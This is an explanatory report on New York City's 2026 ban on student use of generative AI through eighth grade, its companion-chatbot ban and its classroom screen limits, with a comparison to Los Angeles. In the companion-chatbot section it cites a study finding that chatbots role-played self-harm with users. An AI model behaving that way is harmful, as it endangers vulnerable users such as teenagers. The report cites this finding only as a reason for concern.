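# New York City's September 2026 ban on AI in elementary and middle schools and its limits on classroom screens

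## How New York's schools came to restrict AI

On 2 September 2026 New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and its schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a ban on the use of generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request, by students from 2-K (the city's free preschool programme for two-year-olds) through eighth grade. The ban, which officials call a moratorium, lasts for the 2026-27 school year. It covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the school system, according to the NYC Mayor's Office press release *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The same policy keeps individual tablets and laptops out of class through second grade and recommends daily screen limits of 30 minutes in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8. It bars companion chatbots, which are built to act as friends or confidants, in every grade. High schools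 may try out five approved AI tools with at most 50,000 students, and every high school student is to take two short classes a year about AI. The policy makes exceptions for students with disabilities and students learning English, and teachers may still use AI to plan lessons.

### The school system and the city's definitions

New York City Public Schools, also called the Education Department, is the largest school system in the United States. It has 1,600 schools and 150,000 employees, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Schools Don't Need an AI Plan. They Need a Teacher Support Plan*. Chalkbeat, a nonprofit education news site, puts enrollment in kindergarten through twelfth grade at roughly 800,000. The Center Square, a news service, gives just over 900,000 for the whole system, the figure that fits the mayor's "two-thirds".

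The mayor controls the city's school system and appoints its chancellor. State lawmakers must periodically renew that control, which was due to expire in June 2026. Chalkbeat (2026) reported that in April Mamdani was lobbying them to extend it for four years. A separate body, the Panel for Educational Policy, votes on matters such as opening and closing schools. Because the mayor controls the system, campaigners against AI in classrooms directed their pressure at him.

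The ban applies only to generative AI, meaning systems that create new text, images, audio or other content in response to a user's instructions. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, the New York City Public Schools web page that sets out the policy, describes artificial intelligence more broadly, as computer systems that find patterns, make predictions or create content. A program that only predicts a child's reading level from past answers would therefore fall outside the ban, even if the vendor sells it as AI.

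The department does not define the other term, "student-facing". It contrasts student-facing AI with AI used by teachers and staff, so the term presumably means tools that students operate themselves. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) gives chatbots and tutors that respond to prompts as examples. On this reading, a teacher may use a chatbot to draft a worksheet for a class of nine-year-olds, but the students may not use the chatbot themselves.

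### The 2023 block on ChatGPT

This was the department's second attempt at a ban. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the fall of 2022, and in January 2023 the department blocked it on school devices and networks, citing harm to student learning. Los Angeles had done the same shortly before. In *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) counts New York among the first educational bodies in the country to act.

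The block lasted about four months. In May 2023 David Banks, then the schools chancellor, wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had "overlooked the potential of generative AI", according to a history of the policy by BetaNYC, a civic technology group. Banks and his team had seen teachers at a Queens middle school use ChatGPT to debate the ethics of AI and check the accuracy of its answers, and the department promised to help teachers explore such tools with their students. Education Week (2023) asked whether any restriction on ChatGPT would remain but had not received an answer by publication.

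The city then went almost three years without a firm citywide policy. Many schools wrote their own rules, and many others avoided the subject. While running for mayor in 2025, Mamdani told business leaders that AI could help with lesson plans, then partly retracted that. In a candidate survey, he accused Mayor Eric Adams of a "cavalier approach" to AI in schools and promised to set guardrails before any expansion, according to *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools* (Touré, 2026).

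### The guidance of March 2026

Samuels became chancellor in January 2026. On 24 March the department published preliminary guidance that its staff had been developing for about a year, mostly before he took office. New York City Public Schools (2026) called the guidance a "first iteration" and invited comments for 45 days, until 8 May.

The 30-page document sorted uses of AI by the colours of a traffic light:

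- **Green**, go ahead: brainstorming lesson plans, drafting routine messages, scheduling, formatting documents.
- **Yellow**, proceed with caution: looking for trends in student data, translating material for bilingual learners, adapting it for students with disabilities. A trained professional had to check the output before anyone used it with students.
- **Red**, prohibited: grading, discipline, placement, behaviour monitoring, counselling, crisis intervention, and writing the legally binding plans for students with disabilities.

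Nearly all of these examples are about adults. Student use, which worried parents most, got very little space. The department listed it as yellow, which, as Mills Rodrigo describes it, left the decision to individual teachers. The department had not yet decided whether students could use AI for homework or use personal chatbot accounts alongside approved tools. Remapping Debate's *But our deal with the devil will be a good one* (2026), a scathing review, pointed out that this was only "Phase 1" of four. Rules on academic integrity and "cognitive offloading" (letting the machine do the thinking) were still "under development", and the department promised a full playbook three months later.

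Samuels defended the guidance in an interview, saying that students and teachers were already using AI and schools therefore needed strong guardrails (*In NYC classes, teachers can use AI to plan*, The Star, reprinted from The New York Times). One critic, Kelly Clancy, who founded Parents for AI Caution, told Chalkbeat that the city should first have to prove that AI was better for her children than an ordinary classroom with a teacher. It also hurt the city's case that an internal task force had written the guidance with input from an advisory council that included Google, OpenAI and other companies hoping for school contracts.

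Clancy's group belonged to the AIM Coalition (AI Moratorium for NYC Schools), an alliance of parents, teachers and advocates that had formed the previous fall. On the day of the release, the coalition criticized the department in a statement carried by News 12, a local television channel. The statement highlighted the department's admission in the guidance that the long-term effects of AI on how children learn "are not fully understood".

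### The petition, the rally and the cancelled high school

The coalition already had a petition running, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, written by Leonie Haimson, who has campaigned on New York education issues for 25 years. It cited risks to privacy, thinking skills, creativity and the environment. The petition had about 1,500 signatures when the guidance came out, nearly 2,000 by mid-April and more than 3,000 by late May. That is fast growth, though from a small base in a system of 900,000 students.

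On 16 April the coalition rallied in City Hall Park and delivered the petition to Ailish Brady, a senior education adviser at City Hall. The rally was awkward for the mayor because some of his allies attended. Touré found members of an advocacy group that had endorsed him, along with Brad Lander, the former city comptroller whom Mamdani was backing for Congress, and Alexa Avilés, a City Council member and fellow democratic socialist. Kaliris Salas-Ramirez, a parent on the coalition's steering committee, reminded the crowd that the mayor, who controls the schools, could call off the June deadline. The department replied that many students and educators were already using AI in their own lives and that it would keep consulting school communities.

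Eleven days later, on 27 April, Samuels withdrew the proposal for Next Generation Technology High School, the department's most visible AI project. The Panel for Educational Policy had been scheduled to vote on it on 29 April. The school would have been the city's first high school with a focus on AI. It was to open in Lower Manhattan that fall with about 100 ninth-graders and grow to about 450 students, who would also have studied computer science, robotics and advanced mathematics.

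The withdrawal was partly a first victory for the anti-AI campaign. Gregory Faulkner, who chairs the panel, said he did not believe a single member would have voted for the school, and that anything with "even a hint of AI" now met strong opposition. But he also said he would have voted no because the school meant to select its students by academic record, a practice that critics blame for segregation, according to The Star's *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash* (2026), another New York Times reprint. People on both sides had spoken at a public hearing two weeks earlier, the New York Daily News (2026) reported. Samuels withdrew three unrelated and equally contentious proposals for schools on the Upper West Side at the same time. The department's letter to families, in New York City Public Schools' *School Utilization Proposals* (2026), attributes all four withdrawals to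 calls for more engagement and does not mention AI as a reason. Samuels, however, told Chalkbeat that he wanted to finish the AI guidance before proposing schools of this kind.

### From "missed the mark" to the ban

The department had received more than 6,000 comments by the time the comment period closed on 8 May, with 48% from educators and 42% from parents. The later official count was nearly 6,500. These figures do not measure how many commenters wanted a ban.

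Samuels publicly changed his position on 26 May, at an event at Bank Street College of Education. "We missed the mark," he said, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026). He had initially believed that AI was here and the schools had to work out how to live with it. He had thought opponents were afraid of the technology, but after hearing from families he concluded that they were angry and distrusted institutions, the department's data security and the companies selling the software. He said the department was looking closely at restrictions for the youngest students, particularly those aged three to five.

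Twenty-nine of the City Council's 51 members wrote to the mayor and chancellor on 9 June, asking them to "immediately pause" generative AI in schools, except in lessons about its risks, until the city had developed rigorous guardrails. Avilés had drafted the letter with education advocates, according to a Daily News report on ArcaMax. The signers included Carmen De La Rosa, chair of the Council's technology committee, who had contributed a supportive statement to the department's March announcement.

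The final guidance was due that month, but the department missed the deadline. At a Council hearing in late June, officials partly blamed the delay on a "shifting national conversation", which Amin of Chalkbeat noted had escalated within weeks. Their explanation had some basis. The day after Samuels spoke at Bank Street, Randi Weingarten, president of the country's second-largest teachers' union and an early supporter of AI for teachers, had called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools.

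In early July Samuels asked principals to stop buying educational software until the new rules were ready. Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026) called this the most concrete step the city had taken so far. The pause also affected a good deal of software unrelated to AI. Two weeks before classes began, administrators interviewed for Chalkbeat's *NYC schools head toward first day without gradebooks and other software* (2026) still could not renew electronic gradebooks or digital hall passes.

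The plan leaked on the night of 1 September. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) reported it, citing four people who had seen a presentation by education officials. Mamdani and Samuels officially announced it the next morning, eight days before school started on 10 September. Los Angeles announced its own moratorium later on 2 September.

### What changed between March and September, and why

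Very little changed for teachers. Samuels said at the announcement that the guidance to them "stands where we were in March". They may use AI to plan but not to grade. The red list also stayed largely in place. The March guidelines already ruled out grading, discipline and counselling by AI, so BetaNYC overstates the case when it writes that they "restricted nothing".

The rules changed most for students. In March a third-grader could use generative AI at school if a teacher judged it appropriate, but from September teachers could no longer allow it outside the policy's exceptions. High school students, who had been in the same loose yellow category, were limited to a short list of approved programmes and career courses. The policy also tightened considerably after Samuels first changed his mind. In May he was suggesting restrictions mainly for children of preschool and kindergarten age,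 but the September ban reaches thirteen-year-olds.

When asked at the press conference how the city had moved from one position to the other, Mamdani said that the spring guidance "was intended to be the beginning of a conversation". According to the transcript, the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), he also said that schools had until then operated without central guidance on AI. Moments later, Samuels told reporters that the March guidance to teachers still applied. Mamdani's account of a conversation is partly right, since the department asked for comments in March and described the document as a first version. But Samuels explained in May that officials had misjudged how the public felt, which suggests that the change was not planned.

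The organisers give a simpler account. In BetaNYC's phrase, parents forced it, and Clancy has said much the same. BetaNYC is close to the issue (its executive director served on Mamdani's technology transition team and has a child in the city's schools), but several elected officials agree with it. Rita Joseph, a Council member who had signed the June letter, told parents at the announcement that they had signed petitions and filled inboxes, and that "Government listened". Jennifer Gutiérrez, another signer, credited "parent and community organizing" in the press release.

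Each concession, from the high school to the purchasing freeze, came after a round of public pressure, which suggests that the organisers influenced the outcome. It is harder to separate the local campaign's effect from that of the national shift officials cited in June, since both grew in the same weeks. Mamdani also had his own reasons to give way. He had campaigned on ending mayoral control of the schools, then reversed himself shortly before taking office. Chalkbeat reported in April that his case to state lawmakers for keeping that control rested partly on convincing them that he would respond to what communities wanted.

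## The ban on student use of generative AI through eighth grade

New York City Public Schools states the ban in one sentence of its guidance: software "that uses student-facing generative AI is not permitted" in grades 2-K through 8. The press release from the NYC Mayor's Office uses almost the same wording, applies it to "all software" of this kind, and sets the term at one year, the 2026-27 school year. Neither document gives a calendar end date. New York City Public Schools has published at least two versions of its guidance page with small differences (only one has a section on buying software), but the rule is the same in both.

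The rule restricts students' use of AI software, but teachers may still talk about AI. A sixth-grade class could spend a lesson on why chatbots get facts wrong, as long as the students do not use one. The city has probably not planned any such lessons. Gale Brewer, a City Council member quoted in the press release, welcomed "age-appropriate AI literacy in K–8", but according to BetaNYC's *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (2026), the release describes AI lessons only for high school. The guidance does not include any for younger students either.

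The mayor's office said the policy "eliminates AI use for students" through eighth grade. That overstates the ban, which covers only generative AI and has exceptions.

The label "primary school ban" is too narrow. Primary school in England ends at age eleven, and American elementary school usually ends with fifth grade. The moratorium covers three more years, through the end of middle school, when students are thirteen or fourteen. It probably changes the most in those years, since a seventh-grader has essays to write and can type a decent prompt. It also starts well before primary school, with two-year-olds. Because it goes by grade, a school that runs from sixth through twelfth grade has to apply one set of rules to its younger students and another to its older ones.

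### Which schools and programmes it binds

The ban also applies to some programmes that the department does not run. Preschools that outside organizations run under city contracts must follow the AI and screen rules, as well as the technology guidelines in the department's handbook for early childhood programmes. Community organizations must follow the same AI and screen rules when they teach during school hours in a school building or at a contracted site.

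Afterschool programmes run under a different city agency, the Department of Youth and Community Development, or under community organizations, so New York City Public Schools promises only to give providers guidance in line with its policy. A ten-year-old who may not use a chatbot during the school day could in principle use one in the same room after school, unless the provider adopts the city's rule.

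The ban does not cover homework done at home on a family computer. The March draft had left the question of homework open, and Chalkbeat found nothing more specific in the September version, even on cheating. Samuels said schools would need parents' help.

The guidance does not mention charter schools, which are publicly funded but privately run. The moratorium is a district policy, and state law fairly clearly exempts charter schools from it, though any of them may adopt it. Section 2854 of the Education Law (New York State Senate, *General requirements*, 2023) frees charter schools from school district rules and policies, except on health and safety, civil rights, student assessment, and anything required by the school's own charter or the charter school law. The New York State Education Department's *Parents guide to charter schools in NYS* (2021) describes the same exemption.

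The ban is probably not a health and safety requirement, although Samuels introduces the policy with the words "putting safety first". The department justifies the rule through eighth grade by saying that generative AI can get in the way of human interaction and hands-on learning, which is a claim about teaching. Where a charter school and a district school share a building, students of the same age may therefore be under different rules.

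### Companion chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude

The policy bans companion chatbots in every grade, including high school. The ban comes from one sentence in the press release: "Companion chatbots will be prohibited across all grades." The NYC Mayor's Office did not define companion chatbots or give a reason for the ban, and nobody brought it up at the press conference. The written guidance on the department's website does not repeat the rule, so a high school principal who relied on the guidance alone would not learn that the rule exists.

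The rule on companion chatbots adds practically nothing through eighth grade, because the moratorium already bars student-facing generative AI, which includes these chatbots. High school students may use AI only in approved pilots and career courses, so they would have few opportunities to use a companion chatbot either. The rule's main effect is probably to stop anyone from approving one later.

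BetaNYC fairly calls this rule the widest and least discussed part of the policy. It also says the rule has "no exemption", but that is less certain. The press release lists no exemptions to this rule, while the guidance exempts assistive technology in a student's disability plan in all grades. The city has not explained whether the rule or the exemption would prevail if a plan included a talking companion.

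BetaNYC also supplies some of the reasoning that the city left out. It cites an August Washington Post report on a study of more than 50,000 staged conversations, which found that chatbots would still role-play self-harm with users. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher who supports the AIM Coalition's campaign, told Mills Rodrigo that even adults treat chatbots as free therapy and that teenagers are "extremely vulnerable". These are good reasons to worry about companion chatbots, but a rule about school software can do little to limit their use. Teenagers presumably talk to such bots mostly on their own phones and outside school, and state law already bans phone use during the school day.

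ChatGPT and Claude do not appear in the press release or the guidance. The idea that they are banned by name comes from Mamdani's remark, in the NYC Mayor's Office transcript of the press conference, that the city was "not introducing ChatGPT, Claude or anything similar into our curricula". He was making a promise about the five high school pilot programmes. BetaNYC, which also drew on press coverage, generalised it and listed ChatGPT, Claude and similar services as "blocked" in every grade.

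BetaNYC's conclusion is right for the younger grades, because a general chatbot is generative AI and the moratorium bars students from using it. For high school, the conclusion goes beyond the text, because the guidance lets career courses use "certain AI tools" under a teacher's supervision without naming them. A programming course could conceivably use Claude without breaking any written rule. "Blocked" also suggests a filter on the school network like the one used in 2023, which neither document describes. However, advocates who met with city officials told Chalkbeat that the department would shut off Gemini, Google's chatbot, which comes loaded on many students' laptops.

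### Whether central approval exempts a programme

BetaNYC lists "centrally approved instructional programs at every grade" among the exemptions and attributes that list to The New York Times. If that were correct, the department could exempt any AI product from the moratorium just by approving it.

The written guidance does not support this reading. New York City Public Schools mentions centrally approved instruction in a note on exceptions "to screen time limits", with e-books, robotics, coding and simulations as examples. Its separate note on exceptions to the whole policy covers assistive technology and other necessary tools for students with disabilities and students learning English. The press release's list of exceptions does not include central approval either.

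At the press conference, Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, said that the city would turn off the AI even in products that belong to the "Tier 1 curriculum", meaning the core lessons every student gets. The city itself requires some of that material, so if central approval were enough to exempt a product from the ban, these products would be the first to qualify. Her statement is good evidence that central approval, which allows a programme more screen time, does not let it keep its chatbot.

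Chalkbeat lists the required reading and math assessments as exemptions from the AI ban, but the guidance lists them as exceptions to the screen limits. The press release exempts "career readiness programs, like computer science" without mentioning a grade, but the guidance lists career programmes under grades 9 to 12. A seventh-grade coding class may therefore exceed the recommended 45 minutes of screen time, but its students may not use an AI assistant that writes the code.

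### What teachers and other staff may do

Teachers and other staff may use AI for "instructional planning and operational tasks". These include translating materials and drafting messages, according to a department summary that Chalkbeat describes. The tool must first have passed ERMA (Enterprise Request Management Application), the department's privacy and security review, and staff can check its status on an internal website. A teacher who plans a lesson with an unreviewed chatbot on a personal account is therefore breaking the rules, even though planning is a permitted purpose.

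Staff may not use AI for grading, for monitoring behaviour, or for placement, promotion, graduation and "other decisions about students". Only qualified staff may counsel students, step in during a crisis or provide therapy. The guidance is less explicit about special education plans. It states that qualified professionals develop them, which does not strictly rule out a professional using AI to help. Chalkbeat, citing the department's summary, reports that using AI for these plans is prohibited, which matches the March rule.

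The student ban covers only generative AI, whereas the prohibitions for staff cover AI of any kind. For example, the student ban does not apply to a program that predicts from attendance and test scores which students are likely to fail, because the program does not generate text or images. But a principal who used its predictions to decide which children should repeat a grade would be violating the staff rules.

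Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who now heads the Robin Hood Foundation, criticized the policy as a blanket ban "without exceptions" on all uses through middle school. He said educators already use these tools to generate lessons that parents can use at home and to get faster feedback on students' classroom assignments. His description of the policy is wrong, since it has exceptions and does not restrict teachers' planning. His first example appears to be permitted planning, but his second is harder to classify because the line between grading and feedback is unclear. If an approved program lists the most common mistakes in a stack of essays, the teacher is arguably using it to plan the next lesson. If it scores each essay, it is grading. The guidance does not settle whether it is also grading if it writes a comment to each child without giving a score.

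The AIM Coalition has the opposite complaint, telling Mills Rodrigo that it was still concerned about how few limits there are on staff use of AI. A second-grader who never uses a chatbot may still spend the day on worksheets generated by AI. The main safeguard is the teacher, whom the department holds responsible for ensuring that the material is accurate and appropriate.

### Five uses in one classroom

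In a hypothetical fifth-grade class, students study volcanoes in the morning and fractions in the afternoon. None of them has an exemption, and the department has approved the chatbot for staff.

| Use | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher drafts the volcano lesson with the chatbot | Allowed | Planning is a permitted use for staff |
| A student asks the chatbot why volcanoes erupt | Barred | The student is operating generative AI |
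| The teacher asks the same question in class and shows the answer on the big screen | Unclear | The department has not defined "student-facing" |
| Math software predicts which fraction exercise each student should do next | Allowed | Prediction alone is not generative AI |
| Students make slides in a program that has an image generator | Barred unless the generator is off | The generator creates images on request |

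The case for letting a teacher show a chatbot's answers on the class screen is that the teacher does all the typing, and the department allows teachers to use computers and smart boards with a whole class. But that permission comes from the screen-time rules, so it covers only the use of the screen. The permission for staff to use AI covers planning and operational tasks, and a live exchange with a chatbot in front of 25 children is hardly either. If the children call out questions for the teacher to type, they are close to using the chatbot themselves. A cautious teacher could generate the answer the night before, check it and paste it into a slide, which would make it ordinary lesson material even though the children would read the same words.

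The math software is allowed only as long as it just chooses among existing exercises, and the 30-minute recommendation for fifth grade still applies. If it has a tutor that writes hints when a student asks for help, that tutor is generative AI. Software that composes a new word problem each time a student clicks "next" is a borderline case, because the department's definition depends on "a user's instructions" and a click can only loosely be called an instruction.

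Teachers often cannot tell whether a program uses generative AI. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Victor Lee, a Stanford professor who studies AI in education, says it is hard to separate generative AI from other software. He notes that even the predictive text that finishes a sentence in an email now sometimes comes from a generative model.

Read literally, the rule bans the whole slide program if it includes an image generator, because the program is then software that uses student-facing generative AI. Brady described a milder policy, under which the city will turn off the AI where it can and drop the product where it cannot. The class could then still make its slides if the program's AI was turned off. Klein lists Canva and PowerPoint among popular tools with generative features, including help with layout. Nobody has explained whether a slide that the software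 has rearranged counts as new content.

An ordinary web search raises the same problem. Google now puts an AI-written summary above its results by default, so a child who searches for "why do volcanoes erupt" gets generated text without opening a chatbot. Los Angeles has told its students not to interact with these summaries, but Klein points out that this does not help a child who has already read one. New York's guidance does not mention search engines. Lee thinks districts with such bans are mostly thinking of chatbots and tools that write a student's essay or solve the math problem outright. New York's rule is worded more broadly, but if officials mean only those tools, most of the doubtful cases above would be allowed.

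### The claim to be the nation's broadest ban

The mayor's office called the ban the "Nation's Broadest Generative AI Moratorium in Schools" in the headline of its press release. Hours after Mamdani's announcement, the Los Angeles Unified School District imposed a moratorium on AI use on school devices in all grades for the same school year, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

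The Los Angeles rule affects an estimated 378,000 students. According to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026), on district laptops, filtering software called Lightspeed blocks any website or app it categorizes as an AI tool, and a comparable program does the same on tablets. The block also applies on personal devices when students sign in with their district account. Students who do not sign in can still use AI for schoolwork on those devices.

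This was a sharp change for the district's older students. Until then, those aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools once they had taken a lesson on digital citizenship and, according to K-12 Dive, reviewed the district's policy on responsible use. Some of New York's eighth-graders would have qualified under that rule.

Whether New York's ban is the broadest depends on what one counts:

- **Students:** New York's is larger, with nearly 600,000 against 378,000, but only because its school system is more than twice the size.
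- **Share of the system:** Los Angeles covers everyone. New York covers about two-thirds.
- **Grades:** Los Angeles goes through twelfth grade. New York stops at eighth and lets up to 50,000 high school students try AI in pilots.
- **AI inside other products:** New York may go deeper here. It has promised to switch off AI features within more than 38 classroom programs, whereas a filter that sorts whole websites and apps could miss a chatbot inside an ordinary reading program.

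The last point is the best argument for the city's claim, but it depends on how well New York keeps its promise and on how Los Angeles handles such features, which Dale does not cover. In the ordinary sense of the word, the Los Angeles moratorium is broader, though the mayor's office may well have been right for a few hours. News From The States likewise called New York's approach "similar but less broad". The Associated Press' *NYC, the nation's largest school system, bans AI for students* (2026) simply reported both the city's claim and the Los Angeles block.

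Chicago could still take either city's place. Axios reports that school board candidates there are signing a pledge that demands a three-year moratorium.

Norway has chosen a more gradual approach. According to BetaNYC, it allows almost no AI in the classroom before age 13, supervised use from 14 to 16, and lessons in using it deliberately from 17 to 19. New York's cut-off comes at about the same age as Norway's first one, and its flat ban is, if anything, stricter for younger children, so BetaNYC is only partly right to present Norway as going further. A fifteen-year-old in Norway may use AI under supervision, while one in New York first needs a place in a pilot or a career course. Norway's advantage is its plan for what comes after the ban. Mamdani defended New York's age limit by comparing AI to a kitchen, where a six-year-old is too young to use the stove but a sixteen-year-old can learn.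 Norway's rules fit that comparison better than his own do because they set out when the learning begins and how it progresses.

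## The limits on tablets and laptops in class

The policy also limits how long a student may work alone on a computer or tablet in class, whether or not the software contains any AI. New York City Public Schools sets the limits by grade:

| Grades | Individual screen time in class | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2-K to 2 | None | Prohibition |
| 3 to 5 | No more than 30 minutes a day | Recommendation |
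| 6 to 8 | No more than 45 minutes a day | Recommendation |
| 9 to 12 | No figure | No limit stated |

Only the limit for the youngest children is binding. At the press conference, Samuels said that through second grade "there will be no one-to-one device use", but he called the minutes for older students "our recommendation", according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript. A fourth-grade teacher who keeps the class on laptops for an hour exceeds the recommended time but does not break a rule.

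The press release from the NYC Mayor's Office is less clear because it describes screen time through second grade as "restricted", which could mean that a little is allowed. K-12 Dive repeated the word, but Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*, wrote that the policy bans school-issued devices in those grades. The guidance is more detailed than the press release and uses the word "no", which matches what Samuels said.

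The policy sets precise time limits for older students, but schools don't have to keep to them. Some descriptions made the policy sound tougher than it is. Taitt wrote of "strict new limits" in *No AI until high school*, a preview for the television station WABC, and Lincoln Restler, a City Council member who spoke at the announcement, praised the policy's "precise amounts of time".

High schools have no numerical limit. The guidance does say that individual screens in class should be used "sparingly", with direct supervision and a clear instructional purpose. This general rule seems to apply to high schools too, because it names no grades.

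### What counts toward the limit

The guidance lists four exceptions. Besides assistive technology for students with disabilities, they are:

- assessments, such as the short tests that screen for reading problems or diagnose gaps in math
- out-of-school learning, such as days of remote instruction
- centrally approved instruction, with e-books, robotics, coding and simulations as examples

None of the exceptions is tied to a grade, so they presumably apply to the youngest children too. A first-grader could take a reading test on a tablet or read an approved e-book without the school breaking the rule. This fits Gould's report, published before the announcement, that "most" students through second grade would get no individual devices. The press release's word "restricted" fairly describes what a first-grade classroom may look like, though it is a poor statement of the rule.

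A fifth-grader might take a 20-minute diagnostic test in the morning, read a centrally approved e-book for 15 minutes and practise fractions on a laptop for 25 minutes after lunch. The test and the e-book are exempt, so only 25 of those 60 minutes count toward the recommended limit of 30. Typing a book report for ten more minutes would put the child over the limit, but ten minutes of approved coding would not, because that is also exempt.

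This calculation treats the fractions program as ordinary software. If it qualified as "centrally approved instruction", the child's official screen time would be zero. The phrase can hardly cover every program that has passed ERMA, the department's privacy and security review, because all software must pass it before students use it, so almost nothing would count as screen time. The examples suggest a narrower meaning, mostly activities that need a device. But the city also requires some core lessons that come in digital form. Chalkbeat names the digital version of Houghton Mifflin Harcourt's reading curriculum, the most popular of three mandated reading programs. The guidance does not specify whether minutes spent on it count.

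Screens that the teacher controls do not count either. Teachers may use computers, tablets and smart boards with a whole class or a small group in any grade. The department gives no separate reason for this exemption, but it follows from the policy's aim, which is to cut routine individual use that gets in the way of discussion, hands-on work and contact with teachers and classmates. A class that watches a video of a volcano on one screen can still discuss it together.

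Restler said he keeps screens away from his 20-month-old son and wanted a future 2-K teacher to do the same. The limit on individual use would not stop that teacher from showing videos to the whole group, though the handbook for city-contracted preschools might. It is unclear how the limit applies to a shared laptop. The guidance defines individual use as "direct interaction with a computer or tablet", and two children working together on one laptop are arguably both doing that.

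### Why devices return in third grade

Officials did not explain at the announcement why the ban stops after second grade. Chalkbeat offers a reason that applies to several districts: state testing begins in third grade, and students increasingly take the tests on computers, including in New York. A nine-year-old who has never typed a paragraph at school would be at a disadvantage on a typed exam.

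Testing is a sensible reason for New York to allow devices from third grade, but it doesn't require the city to start then, because the tests themselves are exempt from the limits. Utah's new law keeps screens out of class through third grade, with exceptions for testing and computer science, according to Scientific American's *The backlash against screens in schools is escalating*. Los Angeles allows devices from second grade, a year earlier than New York. The testing argument depends on children needing practice with devices, and nobody has shown how much practice a child needs.

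### How the limits fit with the state phone ban

Governor Kathy Hochul's existing ban on phones and other internet-connected devices in school came in with the 2026 state budget, and districts had until 1 August 2025 to adopt their own versions, according to WAMC's *New York state school districts work to adopt cellphone ban policy* (2025). Samuels said the new policy leaves that ban unchanged.

The phone ban covers devices students bring from home, while the screen limits mostly cover devices the school provides. New York City Public Schools' *Cell Phone and Electronic Device Policy* requires students to store personal phones, smartwatches, tablets and laptops from the first bell to the last, including at lunch and recess. The ban does not apply to school-issued laptops. A high school student must therefore keep a phone put away all day but could spend every period on a school Chromebook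 without exceeding any stated limit.

According to the phone page, students may keep using school-issued devices for classwork. That was written for the 2025-26 school year and is now mostly out of date for children in second grade and below. A principal can still let students use their own laptops for a lesson. That time would presumably count toward the new limits, since the guidance defines screen time by what the student is doing, not by who owns the device.

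### The evidence on classroom devices

About 88% of American public schools give every child a device, in some cases from age five, according to Scientific American's *Should schools limit kids’ screen time?*, which reviewed the research after Los Angeles resolved to cut back on screen time in schools.

Studies have linked heavy screen use to anxiety, depression, shorter attention and lower grades. Elizabeth Keren-Kolb, an education researcher at the University of Michigan, told the magazine that most of these studies define "excessive use" as more than five or six hours straight of passive entertainment. That is more than ten times the half hour New York recommends, and passive entertainment is a different activity from classwork. The studies that found lower achievement tied it to television and video games, not to screen time overall. Keren-Kolb said studies have not shown that classroom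 tasks such as writing papers or looking up information harm health or achievement.

*On–Off Childhood?*, a rapid review of research on technology and children's health, links excessive screen time to poor sleep, anxiety and academic difficulties, but finds that children can benefit when adults guide educational use. These links do not show that screen time causes the problems, since a child who is already struggling at school may also watch more television.

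What children do on a screen seems to matter a good deal. Scientific American reports that programs that only drill new skills do not promote learning, while interactive ones that give feedback as the child works show benefits. New York's exceptions follow this distinction in places, probably by accident. Approved robotics, coding and simulations, which are mostly interactive, do not count toward the limits, while a worksheet on a laptop does. But even an excellent interactive math program counts as much as drill if it lacks central approval.

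In a 2026 survey by the EdWeek Research Center, described in Scientific American, teachers said educational technology helped students' engagement and mastery of skills but hurt their social skills, well-being and behaviour in class. The survey recorded teachers' opinions and had no device-free classrooms for comparison. Still, the results fit the department's argument quite well, because the harms teachers reported are in how children get on with one another.

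This evidence is weakest for the strictest rule, which covers the youngest children. None of these findings isolates whether six-year-olds learn to read or count better in a class without individual tablets, and the department's policy page does not name a study of that question. *Digital Transition and Mental Health in School Settings*, a review of whether handwriting still matters, raises concerns about early and poorly regulated screen exposure, including its effects on attention and social interaction, but also says devices may support learning within well-structured teaching. The review gives a reason to be careful with young children, but it does not show that no screen time is better than ten minutes of it.

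Scientific American describes a study of schools that locked phones in pouches. Disciplinary incidents rose and student well-being fell in the first year, but both improved in later years. Test scores and attendance did not change meaningfully at any point. Limits on laptops may have different effects, but if classrooms adjust to them in a similar way, an evaluation of a one-year policy could cover only the worst year.

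### What the pediatricians recommend

The department's page lists a policy statement by the American Academy of Pediatrics as a resource for families. The statement, *Digital Ecosystems, Children, and Adolescents* (Munzer, Parga-Belinkie, Milkovich et al., 2026), does not support New York's minute caps. Its abstract warns against viewing children's media use in terms of "screen limits alone".

The academy's earlier guidance included a limit of two hours a day, but its new statement sets none, as Coffey (2026) reported in *New AAP ‘Screen Time’ Recommendations Focus Less on Screens*. Cori Cross, a Los Angeles pediatrician who helped develop the recommendations, explained the change in an interview with Prothero (2026), in *Strict Screen-Time Limits?*. She said that children now use screens to take notes, check the weather and call their grandparents. Parents could not work out which minutes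 were entertainment, and many gave up trying.

The American Academy of Pediatrics (2026) recommends that families make a media plan instead of following a set limit, and that they consider five things: the individual child, the content, whether the child uses media to calm down, what media use crowds out, and how the family talks about media. It asks companies to turn off autoplay and targeted advertising for minors, and governments to pay for libraries, child care and children's programming. The academy's summary of its statement mentions schools mainly to suggest evidence-based phone policies. Libby Milkovich, a co-author, told Coffey that she hoped the next report would look further at schools and screen time.

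The academy's statement neither supports nor opposes a 30-minute cap in a fifth-grade classroom, because it is mostly about children's lives outside the classroom. Its idea of "crowding out" supports the city's case most. The department applies the same idea to the school day, worrying that individual devices displace conversation, reading and hands-on work. But that argument concerns what children would otherwise be doing, and it gives no basis for choosing 30 or 45 minutes as the limit. Cross also consulted on the Los Angeles board's resolution, which called for maximum times by grade, so at least one of the academy's experts apparently considers school limits compatible with the new approach.

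She told Prothero that she does not mind videos in class, but that elementary schools should think harder about homework on screens, since nobody may be watching the child at home. New York's limits cover screen use "in class", so they do not apply to homework.

### The Los Angeles limits

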